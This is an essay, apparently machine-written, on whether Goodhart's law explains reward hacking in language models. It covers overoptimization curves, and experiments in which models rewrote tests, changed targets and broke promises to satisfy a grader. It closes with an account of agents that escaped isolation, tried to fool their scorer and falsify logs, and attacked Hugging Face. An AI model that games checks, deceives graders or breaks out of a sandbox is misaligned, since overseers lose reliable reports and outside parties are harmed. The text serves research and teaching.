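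Craver makes the case in *When mechanistic models explain* with one of biology's great successes. In 1952 Hodgkin and Huxley published equations for the action potential, the brief electrical pulse of a nerve cell. They describe the pulse's shape, speed and threshold very well. The part for sodium is $G_{\text{Na}}m^3h(V-V_{\text{Na}})$, where $V$ is voltage and $m$ and $h$ change with voltage and time. Hodgkin and Huxley used two such variables to make the curves easier to fit. They wrote that very different equations would probably have predicted just as well, and that the success of their equations was no evidence for the mechanism they had in mind. Researchers could explain the pulse only after they discovered the protein channels that let sodium and potassium through the cell's membrane.

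Until then, "channel" was what Craver calls a filler term, a word that holds a place in an explanation without describing what happens there. Other examples are "activate", "encode", "represent" and "process". A filler term is harmless as long as people remember that it is one, or can replace it with a known process when asked. People who forget are left with "an illusion of understanding". Between 1965 and 1973, prominent biophysicists would stand up at meetings and demand that anyone using the word "channel" first declare that it implied nothing about the mechanism.

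The filler term in Goodhart's law is "optimize". For the boat, a teacher can replace it with known steps: the agent plays, the game awards points, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. Nobody has supplied such steps for the language models in the gridworlds, so "the model optimized the visible reward" means little more than that the visible reward was high.

Craver wants mechanisms mainly for the sake of control. People who know how something works can predict what it will do when conditions change. Craver describes experiments by Daniel Povinelli in which chimpanzees used a stick to get a peanut out of a clear tube with a small trap in the bottom. Three of the seven learned to avoid the trap, apparently by following the rule that the stick goes in at the end farther from the peanut. They kept following the rule after Povinelli turned the tube over, even though the trap was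 now harmless. Similarly, a student who has learned only that reward hacking calls for a better reward will try to improve the reward even when a sentence in the prompt is the cause.

So a teacher who names a principle should also work through at least one case step by step, and tell students which words are still placeholders. Teachers can do this without giving up on unification. Salmon (1990), who developed the causal approach to explanation, thought it had become possible to substantially reconcile that approach with unification. The check uses both. Its roles and conditions come from Kitcher, and its requirement for a repair reflects Craver's interest in control.

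The causal condition also guards against a weakness in unification. Given the sun's position, anyone can calculate the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, or the height from the shadow, but only the first calculation explains its result. *Explanation and determination* (Gijsbers, 2011) argues that Kitcher's theory cannot account for this difference. Without a causal condition, Goodhart's law would have a similar problem, because it would cover a bad result that merely happened alongside a rising score.

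### Loose roles and strict conditions

Whether a method counts as an instance of a principle depends on how the teacher writes the principle's roles and conditions. At the extremes Kitcher describes, a pattern with no restrictions on its blanks fits every argument, and a pattern with every detail fixed fits only the argument it came from.

The goal is the role in Goodhart's law that most easily becomes too loose. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey that connects reward hacking to the law, defines the goal as the true, unobserved objective that captures what developers want. The definition is reasonable, but it lets a teacher decide what the goal was after seeing the result. Any behavior that someone dislikes can then count as a departure from the true objective. The boat example avoids this problem because OpenAI included the game in a set of tests for racing before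 the agent found the lagoon.

It is hard to design a formal test for looseness. Gijsbers examines a rule Kitcher proposed in 1981, which rejects a pattern if it can be used to derive any sentence at all once anything may fill its blanks. The rule rejects some good explanations, such as explaining that a rose is red because John planted it and John plants only red roses. It also accepts useless ones, such as explaining that something is bigger than the moon by saying that it is bigger than the moon. The prediction in the check is a better safeguard. If a teacher can't think of any evidence that would have contradicted the prediction, the roles are too loose.

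Conditions can also be too strict. Goodhart originally wrote that an "observed statistical regularity" tends to break down when people put pressure on it to control something. OpenAI had only assumed, not observed, that scoring went with finishing the race, so the original law, taken literally, excludes one of its best-known illustrations. But Manheim and Garrabrant think that later writers may have stretched the law until its meaning became ambiguous. A teacher has to choose a version between these extremes and tell students which.

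A standard for good proxies can be so strict that it rejects proxies that work well. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. As Laidlaw and colleagues summarize the result, a proxy meets this definition only if it is equivalent to the true reward up to scaling. Nearly every real proxy is therefore hackable in this sense, including many that work well, so the label gives a student little help in predicting which ones will fail.

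A teacher can test draft conditions on two cases with clear verdicts. The boat should count as an instance of Goodhart's law, and the reward with its sign reversed should not. The conditions are too loose if both count and too strict if neither does. The two cases also make a good exercise for students, because in both the score goes up while the result gets worse.

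## What Goodhart's law predicts when a reward model is optimized

The boat and the traffic simulation show the end result of training on a score. For reward models, researchers have also tracked how true quality changes as optimization gets stronger. The results vary more than one would expect from Goodhart's law.

An online lesson, *Reward Hacking and Goodhart's Law*, shows what a student can miss. It calls long-windedness, flattery, stated reasoning that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer, and tampering with the evaluator "the same problem in different costumes". It also gives a single curve for optimization against a reward model, in which quality rises, peaks and falls, and describes the fall as inevitable. A student would conclude that any imperfect reward model eventually makes outputs worse, and would look for one defense against all four failures.

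### Four variants of the law

Manheim and Garrabrant divide Goodhart effects into four variants, and each has a version for reward models:

- Regressional: the proxy is the goal plus noise. If a reward model's score is an answer's quality plus a random error, the highest-scoring answer is probably good but also lucky, so it is worse than its score suggests. No inexact measure avoids this.
- Extremal: selection pushes into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Suppose longer answers were better throughout the comparisons that developers used to fit the reward model. It may then give a ten-page answer a very high score, although nobody wants ten pages.
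- Causal: the proxy and the goal are correlated, but raising one doesn't raise the other. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to score length. Padding then raises the score without adding information.
- Adversarial: an agent with different goals exploits the measure. An example would be a policy that identifies which phrases the reward model overrates and uses them deliberately.

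The length examples, from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), show that even one of the lesson's "costumes" can have two different mechanisms. A teacher could ask students how to tell which mechanism is at work. One way is to have people judge the same answer at several lengths. If moderate length helps and only extreme length hurts, developers can keep the benefit by stopping the optimization earlier. If extra length never helps, stopping earlier only limits the padding, and they need a reward model that doesn't reward length. Manheim and Garrabrant note that the variants often occur together, so one training run may need both fixes.

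### Measuring the rise and fall

Human comparisons are too expensive for an experiment with many reward models, so Gao and colleagues replaced human labelers with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. They called this the gold model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the answer with the higher gold score as the preferred one. They then trained proxy reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels and kept the other 10,000 for testing.

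The researchers optimized against each proxy in two ways. One was best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers from a language model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the model's weights. The other was reinforcement learning with the proxy score as the reward.

To measure how far each method had moved the policy, Gao and colleagues used KL divergence. For one prompt $x$, an initial policy $\pi_0$ and an optimized policy $\pi$, it is

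$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

The logarithm is natural, and the divergence is zero when the two policies are identical. If the initial policy gives a particular answer half the time and the optimized policy always gives it, the divergence is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. For best-of-n it is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 5.9 when $n$ is 1,000.

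Gao and colleagues found the simplest formulas by using the square root of the divergence, $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$. With the initial policy's gold score set to zero, the gold score $R$ follows

$$R_{\text{best-of-n}} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ governs the gain and $\beta$ the loss that eventually overtakes it. Setting the slope to zero gives a peak at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-n and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, chosen only for illustration, best-of-n peaks at $d = 1$ and reinforcement learning at about 2.72:

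| $d$ | KL divergence | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.00 | 1.31 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | −0.98 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 16 | −4.00 | 1.23 |

The lesson gives the best-of-n formula for both best-of-n and reinforcement learning and attributes this to Gao and colleagues, but their paper contradicts it. With these numbers, a student who applied the lesson's curve to reinforcement learning would stop at $d = 1$, while the gold score was still rising.

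The two methods have different coefficients, so the table compares only the shapes of the curves. In the experiments, reinforcement learning needed more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods have optimized. The methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted gold scores against proxy scores.

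Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and its predictions held when they then ran the experiment with up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula, however, has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it probably fails very close to the starting point.

The smooth curves are averages over many questions. One question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 answers, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest. With 100, its top-scoring answer was a muddled sentence about a tornado, which had a negative gold score. With 30,000, it was a strange definition of a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge, so the gold model evidently has faults too. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

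Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. A larger policy didn't overoptimize noticeably more, although the researchers compared only two sizes. They also tried a KL penalty, which discourages divergence like the penalty in the traffic simulation. At any given divergence, the gold score was no better than without the penalty, so the penalty worked much like stopping early. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

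### Why noise alone does not cause the fall

Regressional Goodhart comes with an exact formula. Let $X$ be the gold score, $Z$ an independent error, and $\hat{X} = X + Z$ the proxy score. If $X$ and $Z$ are both normally distributed, with means $\mu_X$ and $\mu_Z$ and variances $\sigma_X^2$ and $\sigma_Z^2$, an answer with proxy score $\hat{x}$ has an expected gold score of

$$\mu_X + \frac{\sigma_X^2}{\sigma_X^2+\sigma_Z^2}\,\bigl(\hat{x} - \mu_X - \mu_Z\bigr)$$

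Suppose both means are zero and the variances are equal. Quality and luck then contribute equally on average, so a proxy score of 4 predicts a gold score of 2, and a proxy score of 8 predicts 4. More optimization therefore widens the gap between the two scores but never lowers the predicted gold score.

Since the measured gold scores did fall, Gao and colleagues conclude that either another kind of Goodhart effect was present or the noise violated the formula's assumptions. They mainly suspect the extremal effect, in which optimization produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from. They associate regressional effects with $\alpha$ and extremal effects with $\beta$. They did not expect adversarial effects from the models they used, and warn that the curves may not hold when such effects appear. In the lesson, by contrast, extremal and adversarial effects are described as the dominant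 ones in RLHF.

The distinction affects what retraining can fix. Suppose developers divide a run into $k$ equal stages and fit a new reward model to fresh comparisons before each one. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is

$$R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

Retraining therefore adds $\beta d \log k$, which offsets some of the extremal loss. It does not change the $\alpha$ term, so the regressional loss stays the same. The benefit grows with $\log k$, so going from one stage to two helps as much as going from two to four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* also reports diminishing gains from repeated retraining.

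One of the lesson's exercises asks students to reproduce the peak and collapse in a simulation. The true reward is a linear function of some features, and students fit the proxy to a finite sample of true rewards with Gaussian noise added. This setup, as described, should not produce a collapse. If the fitted proxy is also linear, training pushes the policy in one fixed direction, and the true reward changes at a constant rate in that direction. A student whose plot is a straight upward line may therefore have done the exercise correctly.

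### When errors have heavy tails

The formula's prediction can fail if very large errors are common enough. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that $e^{tx}\Pr(X > x)$ goes to infinity for every $t > 0$. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers a proxy equal to true utility plus an independent error, and selects outputs whose proxy score exceeds a rising threshold. It proves that average utility grows without limit if the error's tail is light enough and utility has no upper limit. If the error's tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than utility's, average utility returns to its value before selection.

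When a reward model's error is heavy-tailed, a very high score is by far most likely to come from one enormous error, which gives no information about utility.

Heavy tails also undermine the KL penalty. Suppose the initial policy's outputs have proxy scores above $x$ with probability $1/x^3$, which is a heavy tail. A new policy could produce an output scoring above 10,000 once in every 1,000 attempts. Its average proxy score would rise by more than 10, but its KL divergence from the initial policy would be only about 0.02. If the probability were $e^{-x}$ instead, the same change would require a divergence of about 10. With the heavy tail, a policy can earn a high proxy reward while staying close to the initial policy, and its outputs may be no better on average.

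The lesson includes this result but explains it wrongly. It describes a policy that puts all its probability on the overrated outputs, which would raise the divergence to about 28 in the example above. The penalty fails because a policy can earn a high reward by producing such outputs only rarely, which keeps the divergence small. The lesson also treats heavy-tailed error as a feature of any bounded measurement of an unbounded world, but Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward prevents this kind of failure.

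They also tested two open reward models, scoring tens of thousands of sequences of random tokens as well as text from a chatbot. Most of the score distributions looked light-tailed, and one was ambiguous. A targeted search for overrated sequences found nothing that a policy could exploit with little divergence. Using the best one 1% of the time would require a divergence of about 13 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, so it can't rule out more exploitable ones.

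If reward models usually have light-tailed errors, heavy tails probably don't explain the fall that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the errors there depended on quality, and that the most overrated outputs were also bad. They give an example with light tails throughout, in which utility is normal with variance 1. The proxy adds normal error with variance 4 for ordinary outputs, those with utility between −1 and 1, and is exact for all others.

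The proxy in this example is unbiased at every level of utility, yet selecting for higher proxy scores can still lower average utility. Outputs with a proxy score above 1 have an average utility of about 0.74. For those above 4, the average is about 0.32, because nearly all of them are ordinary outputs whose scores were raised by error. The paper gives the eventual limit as 0, but it is actually 1, since the very highest scores tend to go to the best of the ordinary outputs. Either way, the average stops growing. A student who asks only how large the errors are, and not which outputs have them, would miss this.

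### Three definitions of hacking

A falling gold score is only one possible sign of reward hacking, and formal definitions draw the line in different places. By the strict standard of Skalse and colleagues, two reward functions with expected returns $J_1$ and $J_2$ are hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

The paper's main example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point of true reward. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the proxy and true reward are a hackable pair, because cleaning the attic scores higher on the proxy but lower on the true reward than cleaning the other two rooms. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't.

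The answer changes if the robot can act at random. Switching from always cleaning the kitchen to cleaning the attic half the time raises the proxy reward from 0 to 0.5 but lowers the true reward from 1 to 0.5. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over all such random policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank policies identically or one of them is constant. For any finite set of policies that differ in behavior, less trivial unhackable pairs always exist. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy may never be hacked.

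Laidlaw and colleagues instead ask whether the optimized policy does worse than the base policy. On the illustrative best-of-n curve, the gold score at $d = 1.5$ is 0.375, which is below the peak of 0.5 but above the base policy's score of 0. Gao and colleagues would call this overoptimization, and Skalse and colleagues would call the rewards hackable, but Laidlaw and colleagues would not call it reward hacking unless the score fell below zero, which happens after $d = 2$. A teacher who asks whether a model "hacked its reward" should therefore say which definition the class is using.

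Laidlaw and colleagues also proved a guarantee. Let $r$ be the correlation between the proxy and true reward under the base policy. Let $\Delta\tilde{R}$ and $\Delta R$ be the optimized policy's gains in proxy and true reward over the base policy, each in standard deviations, and let $\chi^2$ be the divergence that their penalty uses. Then

$$\Delta R \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta\tilde{R} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

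With $r = 0.8$, a proxy gain of 1 and a $\chi^2$ divergence of 1, the true reward must rise by at least half a standard deviation. If the divergence is 4, the bound falls to −0.25 standard deviations and no longer guarantees an improvement.

Very unusual outputs increase the $\chi^2$ divergence much more than the KL divergence. In the heavy-tail example, the policy with a KL divergence of 0.02 has a $\chi^2$ divergence of about one million. Laidlaw and colleagues tested both penalties on a language model, using a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. Training without a penalty lowered the true reward from the base policy's 16.37 to 9.16. At the best settings, it reached 16.81 with the KL penalty and 16.94 with the $\chi^2$ penalty. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition.

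### The same curve from other causes

Quality can rise and then fall even without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, the best known of which is direct preference optimization (DPO). The researchers trained models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts and had GPT-4 judge the summaries. As they allowed more KL divergence, quality generally rose and then fell.

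Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, but a quadratic in $d$, like the lesson's curve, fitted them about as well. The lesson's formula is therefore reasonable for these methods and for best-of-n, but not for the reinforcement learning that Gao and colleagues measured.

The cause may differ as well. In RLHF, a common explanation for the fall in quality is that the reward model must score outputs unlike those it was trained on. Direct methods don't score new outputs during training, so this explanation can't apply to them in the same form. Rafailov and colleagues also tried discouraging long answers. This changed the trade-off between quality and divergence, but quality still fell in the end, so reducing length did not solve overoptimization in general. The "costumes" picture would lead a student to expect this result.

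### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Recent theory has made Goodhart's law look less reliable as a prediction of harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) allows the goal and the proxy's error to depend on each other. When the two are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, stricter selection on the proxy keeps raising the goal, even as the correlation between proxy and goal among the selected outputs goes to zero. The paper calls this benign Goodhart.

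Outputs that pass a very high threshold have nearly the same proxy score, so the score is little help in picking the best of them. In the slogan's words, it has stopped being a good measure. Optimizing it still helps, because these outputs are better on average than outputs that pass a lower threshold.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a strong case, in which the largest errors fall on the worst outputs and selection drives the goal to its minimum. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarizes earlier results showing that heavier-tailed errors make optimization first useless and then harmful. But in Majka and El-Mhamdi's strong case, a lighter tail makes the goal fall faster, so heavier tails aren't always worse.

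The shape of the curve can also vary for best-of-n. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the rise and fall as inevitable for a broad class of methods that includes best-of-n, and offers an algorithm for stopping near the peak. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the underlying analysis allows four patterns, depending on the conditions: steady improvement, a rise and fall, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. In its example, which students can check in their heads, a proxy adds the same constant to every output's true reward. This makes every score wrong but leaves the ranking correct, so choosing the highest score can't cause a decline.

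Researchers also have a better idea of how much preference data helps. Gao and colleagues found that more data gave better gold scores and less overoptimization, but no formula as clean as the one for model size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simplified model in which true rewards are normally distributed. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the limit on KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

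$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

The smaller of $K$ and $\log M$ limits the gain. Raising $K$ beyond about $\log M$ brings no further benefit and risks overoptimization, while a much smaller $K$ doesn't make full use of the data.

Aouad and colleagues tested the part about data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They measured the highest gold score each proxy could produce, both with best-of-n and with an idealized form of reinforcement learning that reweights sampled answers. The square root of $\log M$ fitted these peaks well for both methods. $\log M$ itself fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy, but the square root fitted better for the larger proxies when the labels had no noise. They have not tested the law with human raters or with training that changes the policy's weights.

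If it holds there, collecting more comparisons raises the peak slowly. Over the tested range, the number of comparisons grew 500-fold, while $\sqrt{\log M}$ grew by about 40%.

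## Whether every reward hack is a case of Goodhart's law

The overoptimization curves come from experiments in which researchers chose a score, optimized it and tracked quality. Readers can't tell from most reports of reward hacking whether any score ever rewarded the behavior. Goodhart's law is a good guide to some of the cases below. In others, there was no flawed score, or the behavior required a second failure as well as a flawed score.

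### Three behaviors under one name

"Reward hacking" covers three behaviors, and each can occur without the other two.

- Misspecified-reward exploitation: training reinforces unwanted behavior that a flawed reward scores highly. Padding is a common case, and answers grow longer as training continues, as *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* recounts. A padded answer doesn't cheat on the user's task, and the scoring process runs as designed. The repair is to change the reward, for instance by adding comparisons in which the shorter of two equally good answers wins.
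- Task gaming: a model cheats on a task in its instructions. Researchers have produced this by training a model only on honest solutions, in an experiment described below. The repair depends on the cause, which could be the prompt, the training data or the reward.
- Reward tampering: an agent interferes with the process that computes or delivers its reward. A pure case is easiest to imagine. Suppose an agent solves a puzzle correctly, earns one point from an accurate reward function, and then overwrites the file that stores its points. A better scoring rule wouldn't help. The developers need to put the file out of the agent's reach.

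The Countdown-Code experiments show how these combine. Khalifa and colleagues gave each model two files. The solution file held some numbers, a target and a blank for an arithmetic expression that uses the numbers to reach the target. The test file checked the expression, and the model received a reward if the test passed.

Two models learned different cheats. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which went straight into reinforcement learning, changed the target to a number it could reach. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which the researchers had first fine-tuned on worked solutions, rewrote the test so that it always passed. In both cases, training reinforced behavior that the reward function scored highly. Only the 7B model tampered with the check itself, though the distinction is slight because the check relies on the number that the 3B model changed.

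The difference affects how to fix each cheat. Making the test file read-only would stop the 7B model's cheat but not the 3B model's. To stop the 3B model's cheat, the test would need its own copy of the original numbers.

### Cheats that passed the filter

The 7B model probably learned its particular cheat from the worked solutions it was trained on. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote them, and it occasionally cheated, unprompted, when it couldn't find an answer. Khalifa and colleagues followed common practice and kept every solution that passed the test, including those that cheated.

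After fine-tuning on this data, the models almost never cheated. Cheating rose sharply during reinforcement learning, within about 100 steps for the most affected models. In the 7B model, this rise required both the leaked cheats and the flawed reward, and Goodhart's law describes only the reward.

Some researchers now describe this process with tools from population genetics. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, with which biologists track how the average of a trait changes under selection. In a simple version, let $p$ be the share of a model's responses that show some behavior, and let $R_1$ and $R_0$ be the average rewards of responses with and without it. Selection then changes $p$ at a rate proportional to

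$$p(1-p)(R_1 - R_0)$$

If the probability $p$ of a behavior is zero, the behavior can't spread, however much reward it would earn. At $p = 0.5$ it spreads about 25 times as fast as at $p = 0.01$, for the same difference in reward. This is consistent with a cheat that is barely visible after fine-tuning and later becomes dominant. It also suggests why models are most prone to cheating on puzzles they can't solve, since a working cheat earns the reward every time and so has its largest advantage there.

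Khalifa and colleagues tested the effect of prevalence by fine-tuning three smaller models on 2,000 examples each, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. Models trained on more cheats started cheating earlier. All three versions of Llama-3.2-3B ended up cheating about 80% of the time, while Qwen2.5-3B leveled off at about 19% when 5% of its examples were cheats and at roughly half when 10% or 20% were. But prevalence isn't the only factor, since Llama3.1-8B was exposed to the same leaked cheats as the 7B model and never adopted them.

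The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reaches a similar view from a full training pipeline. It reports that a model's behavior after supervised training is highly informative about its later behavior, but that reinforcement learning can dramatically change how common a behavior is. The developers predicted these changes more accurately by combining a behavior's prevalence with its advantage under the reward function.

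The cheating also carried over to other tasks. On HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, the share of cheats among solutions that passed the visible tests rose from 3% for the original 7B model to 38% after both stages of training. The model also cheated in a different way, by copying expected values from the visible tests into its code. A language model judged which solutions were cheats, and its agreement with human judges ranged from moderate to substantial.

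Forbidding the cheat in the prompt during reinforcement learning reduced cheating, but the stricter wording also brought the share of puzzles the model really solved down to zero. Khalifa and colleagues note that the cheats they studied were blatant and took a single turn, so the results may not carry over to an agent that hides its cheating across a long session.

### Hacking learned from honest solutions

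In Countdown-Code the data contained cheats and the reward favored them. A 2025 experiment removed both. The researchers used coding problems that came with test cases, one of them wrong. A program could pass every test only by treating the wrong test's input as a special case, and the researchers counted that as a hack. They proceeded in three steps:

1. They gave GPT-4o-mini a system prompt telling it to pass the tests even if it had to special-case some of them, and warning that it would get no reward otherwise. It hacked 28% of the time.
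2. They sampled ten answers per problem and kept only honest ones. A language model did the first sorting, and the researchers then searched by hand and removed two or three hacks that it had missed. The final set had 146 examples, each with the model's reasoning and an honest program.
3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples with the leading prompt removed, so that it learned to give this reasoning and code in reply to a neutral request.

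Afterwards, the model hacked more often on new problems of the same kind than it had originally. When the researchers kept the leading prompt in the training examples, hacking fell. Both runs used the same honest answers, so mislabeled answers can't explain the difference.

The reasoning probably does. The model mentioned the test cases in half of the examples, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noticed that one was wrong in 20%. In one example, it found the wrong test, considered writing a workaround, and then wrote the correct function. Such thoughts are a response to the leading prompt, so when the prompt is removed for training, the model learns to have them without being prompted.

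The researchers then trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's examples. Hacking rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which both already hacked a lot. In every model, hacking ended up higher than it did when the prompt was kept during training. This is evidence against a purely "subliminal" effect, in which data passes on a trait through patterns that only a closely related model picks up. A subliminal effect may still have contributed, because the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini itself.

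The researchers tested only one coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they wrote that the mechanism is almost certainly not why frontier models hack today. They were surprised that it could outweigh training in which every final answer was honest.

Commenters raised several objections:

- The judge may have missed some hacks. The researchers replied that they had first seen the effect in the multiple-choice version, which needed no judge.
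- Filtering may have favored problems where hacking is unnatural, so that merely talking about a hack there is already unusually hack-minded. Sampling ten answers per problem reduces this bias, since it often yields an honest answer even where hacks are common, but it may not remove it.
- The write-up says that training on honest answers without the prompt produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on nothing but hacks. One commenter called the comparison misleading, because the ordinary training kept the leading prompt and so partly taught the model to follow that prompt.
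- Nobody had trained a model on the programs alone, without the reasoning. The researchers agreed that this would be valuable. Until someone does it, the reasoning is the likely cause but not a proven one.

Goodhart's law doesn't explain why training failed in one run but made the model more honest in the run that kept the original prompt. An honest final answer could be called a proxy for an honest model, but both runs used that proxy. A student who relied on the law would look for labeling errors. Keeping the original prompt worked, and dropping the examples whose reasoning dwells on the tests might work too.

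Reinforcement learning can also spread a trait that isn't part of the reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* includes a toy simulation in which the reward depends on the quality of an action, not on a separate trait. The trait spread when it tended to accompany good quality and declined when it tended to accompany poor quality. If the trait were an unwanted habit of reasoning, improving the measure of quality wouldn't necessarily get rid of it.

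### Whether a trained agent pursues reward

An introductory online textbook on AI safety once explained Goodhart's law by saying that when a reward becomes an AI agent's objective, the agent will do all it can to maximize the reward function. A reader objected that this was either ambiguous or wrong, because a trained agent is not trying to get reward. The textbook then adopted the reader's proposed replacement almost word for word, saying that an AI picks up unwanted behavior when the proxy used as its reward happens to reinforce that behavior. But the same chapter still defines reward hacking as an agent finding loopholes to maximize its reward, so students meet both explanations within a few pages.

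The objection comes from Alex Turner's 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target", which argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, repeats Turner's example of an AI that grabs trash whenever its trash detector responds to something near the center of its view. Reward built this habit, but the habit doesn't refer to reward, so the AI would have no particular interest in a button that delivers reward directly.

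Turner mentored the experiment on honest solutions and counted its result as evidence for this view. One commenter separated two claims. The first, which the experiment supports, is that training on a line of reasoning makes a model use that reasoning more often. The second is that training strengthens the same internal computation that produced the reasoning. The second doesn't follow from the first, because some other computation might produce the same words more easily, and the researchers didn't examine the model's internals.

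In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) agree that a model can earn high reward without representing reward. They call a model reward-seeking only to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. This dependence is hard to observe because a reward-seeker and a well-meaning model act alike whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

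Højmark and colleagues changed what the model believed about the preferences of its grader and of OpenAI's leadership. They took checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, from a run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. They then gave both copies a coding task that the models could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

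| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The later checkpoint was already breaking the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so its behavior changed because it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. Its honesty depended heavily on that belief. On 14 coding evaluations, sensitivity to the grader's supposed coding preferences also tended to rise during training, while sensitivity to other authorities changed comparatively little.

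*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project, but it shows that a teacher shouldn't present reward-seeking as the normal outcome of reinforcement learning.

*Physics of RL* suggests that the diversity of training tasks might make the difference. In its toy model, more diverse tasks make reward-seeking more likely, and enough diversity can make it win even if it is very unlikely at the start. A habit of grabbing trash is rewarded only in tasks with trash, while working out what the grader rewards can raise reward in every task. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at several organizations, offers a formal framework for measuring which training pressures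 make a trait more common. Such measurements could help researchers test arguments about why traits spread, which have mostly been qualitative so far.

The textbook's correction fits this evidence well. The new sentence is true of both the trash-grabber and the late o3 checkpoint because it describes what training does and leaves open what the model's goal is. The old sentence fits only a reward-seeker, and even then imperfectly, since the o3 checkpoint still kept its promise 13% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded breaking it. But the slogan "reward is not the optimization target" is too strong if students take it to mean that no model ever learns to pursue what its grader rewards.

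The repair depends on whether the model has learned a bad habit or seeks reward. Developers can usually expose a bad habit by adding training situations where it leads to the wrong result, and training can then weaken it. A reward-seeker may instead work out what the grader rewards in those situations and do that. Højmark and colleagues warn that it could then score well in training and on alignment tests but still behave badly where nothing is grading it.

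### What moved OpenAI's agents

An incident in July 2026 shows how hard it can be to sort real behavior into these categories. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to capture a "flag" by exploiting a specified weakness in a program. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by researchers at the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research, examines the agents' messages and reasoning.

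Many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake. Within hours of setting up their message board, they worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce any flag they liked. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in an unintended way, so they put most of their effort into fooling it. They built easier versions of the target programs, looked for ways to falsify their logs, and tried to find out how the scoring worked. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about the scorer, and much less to steal answers.

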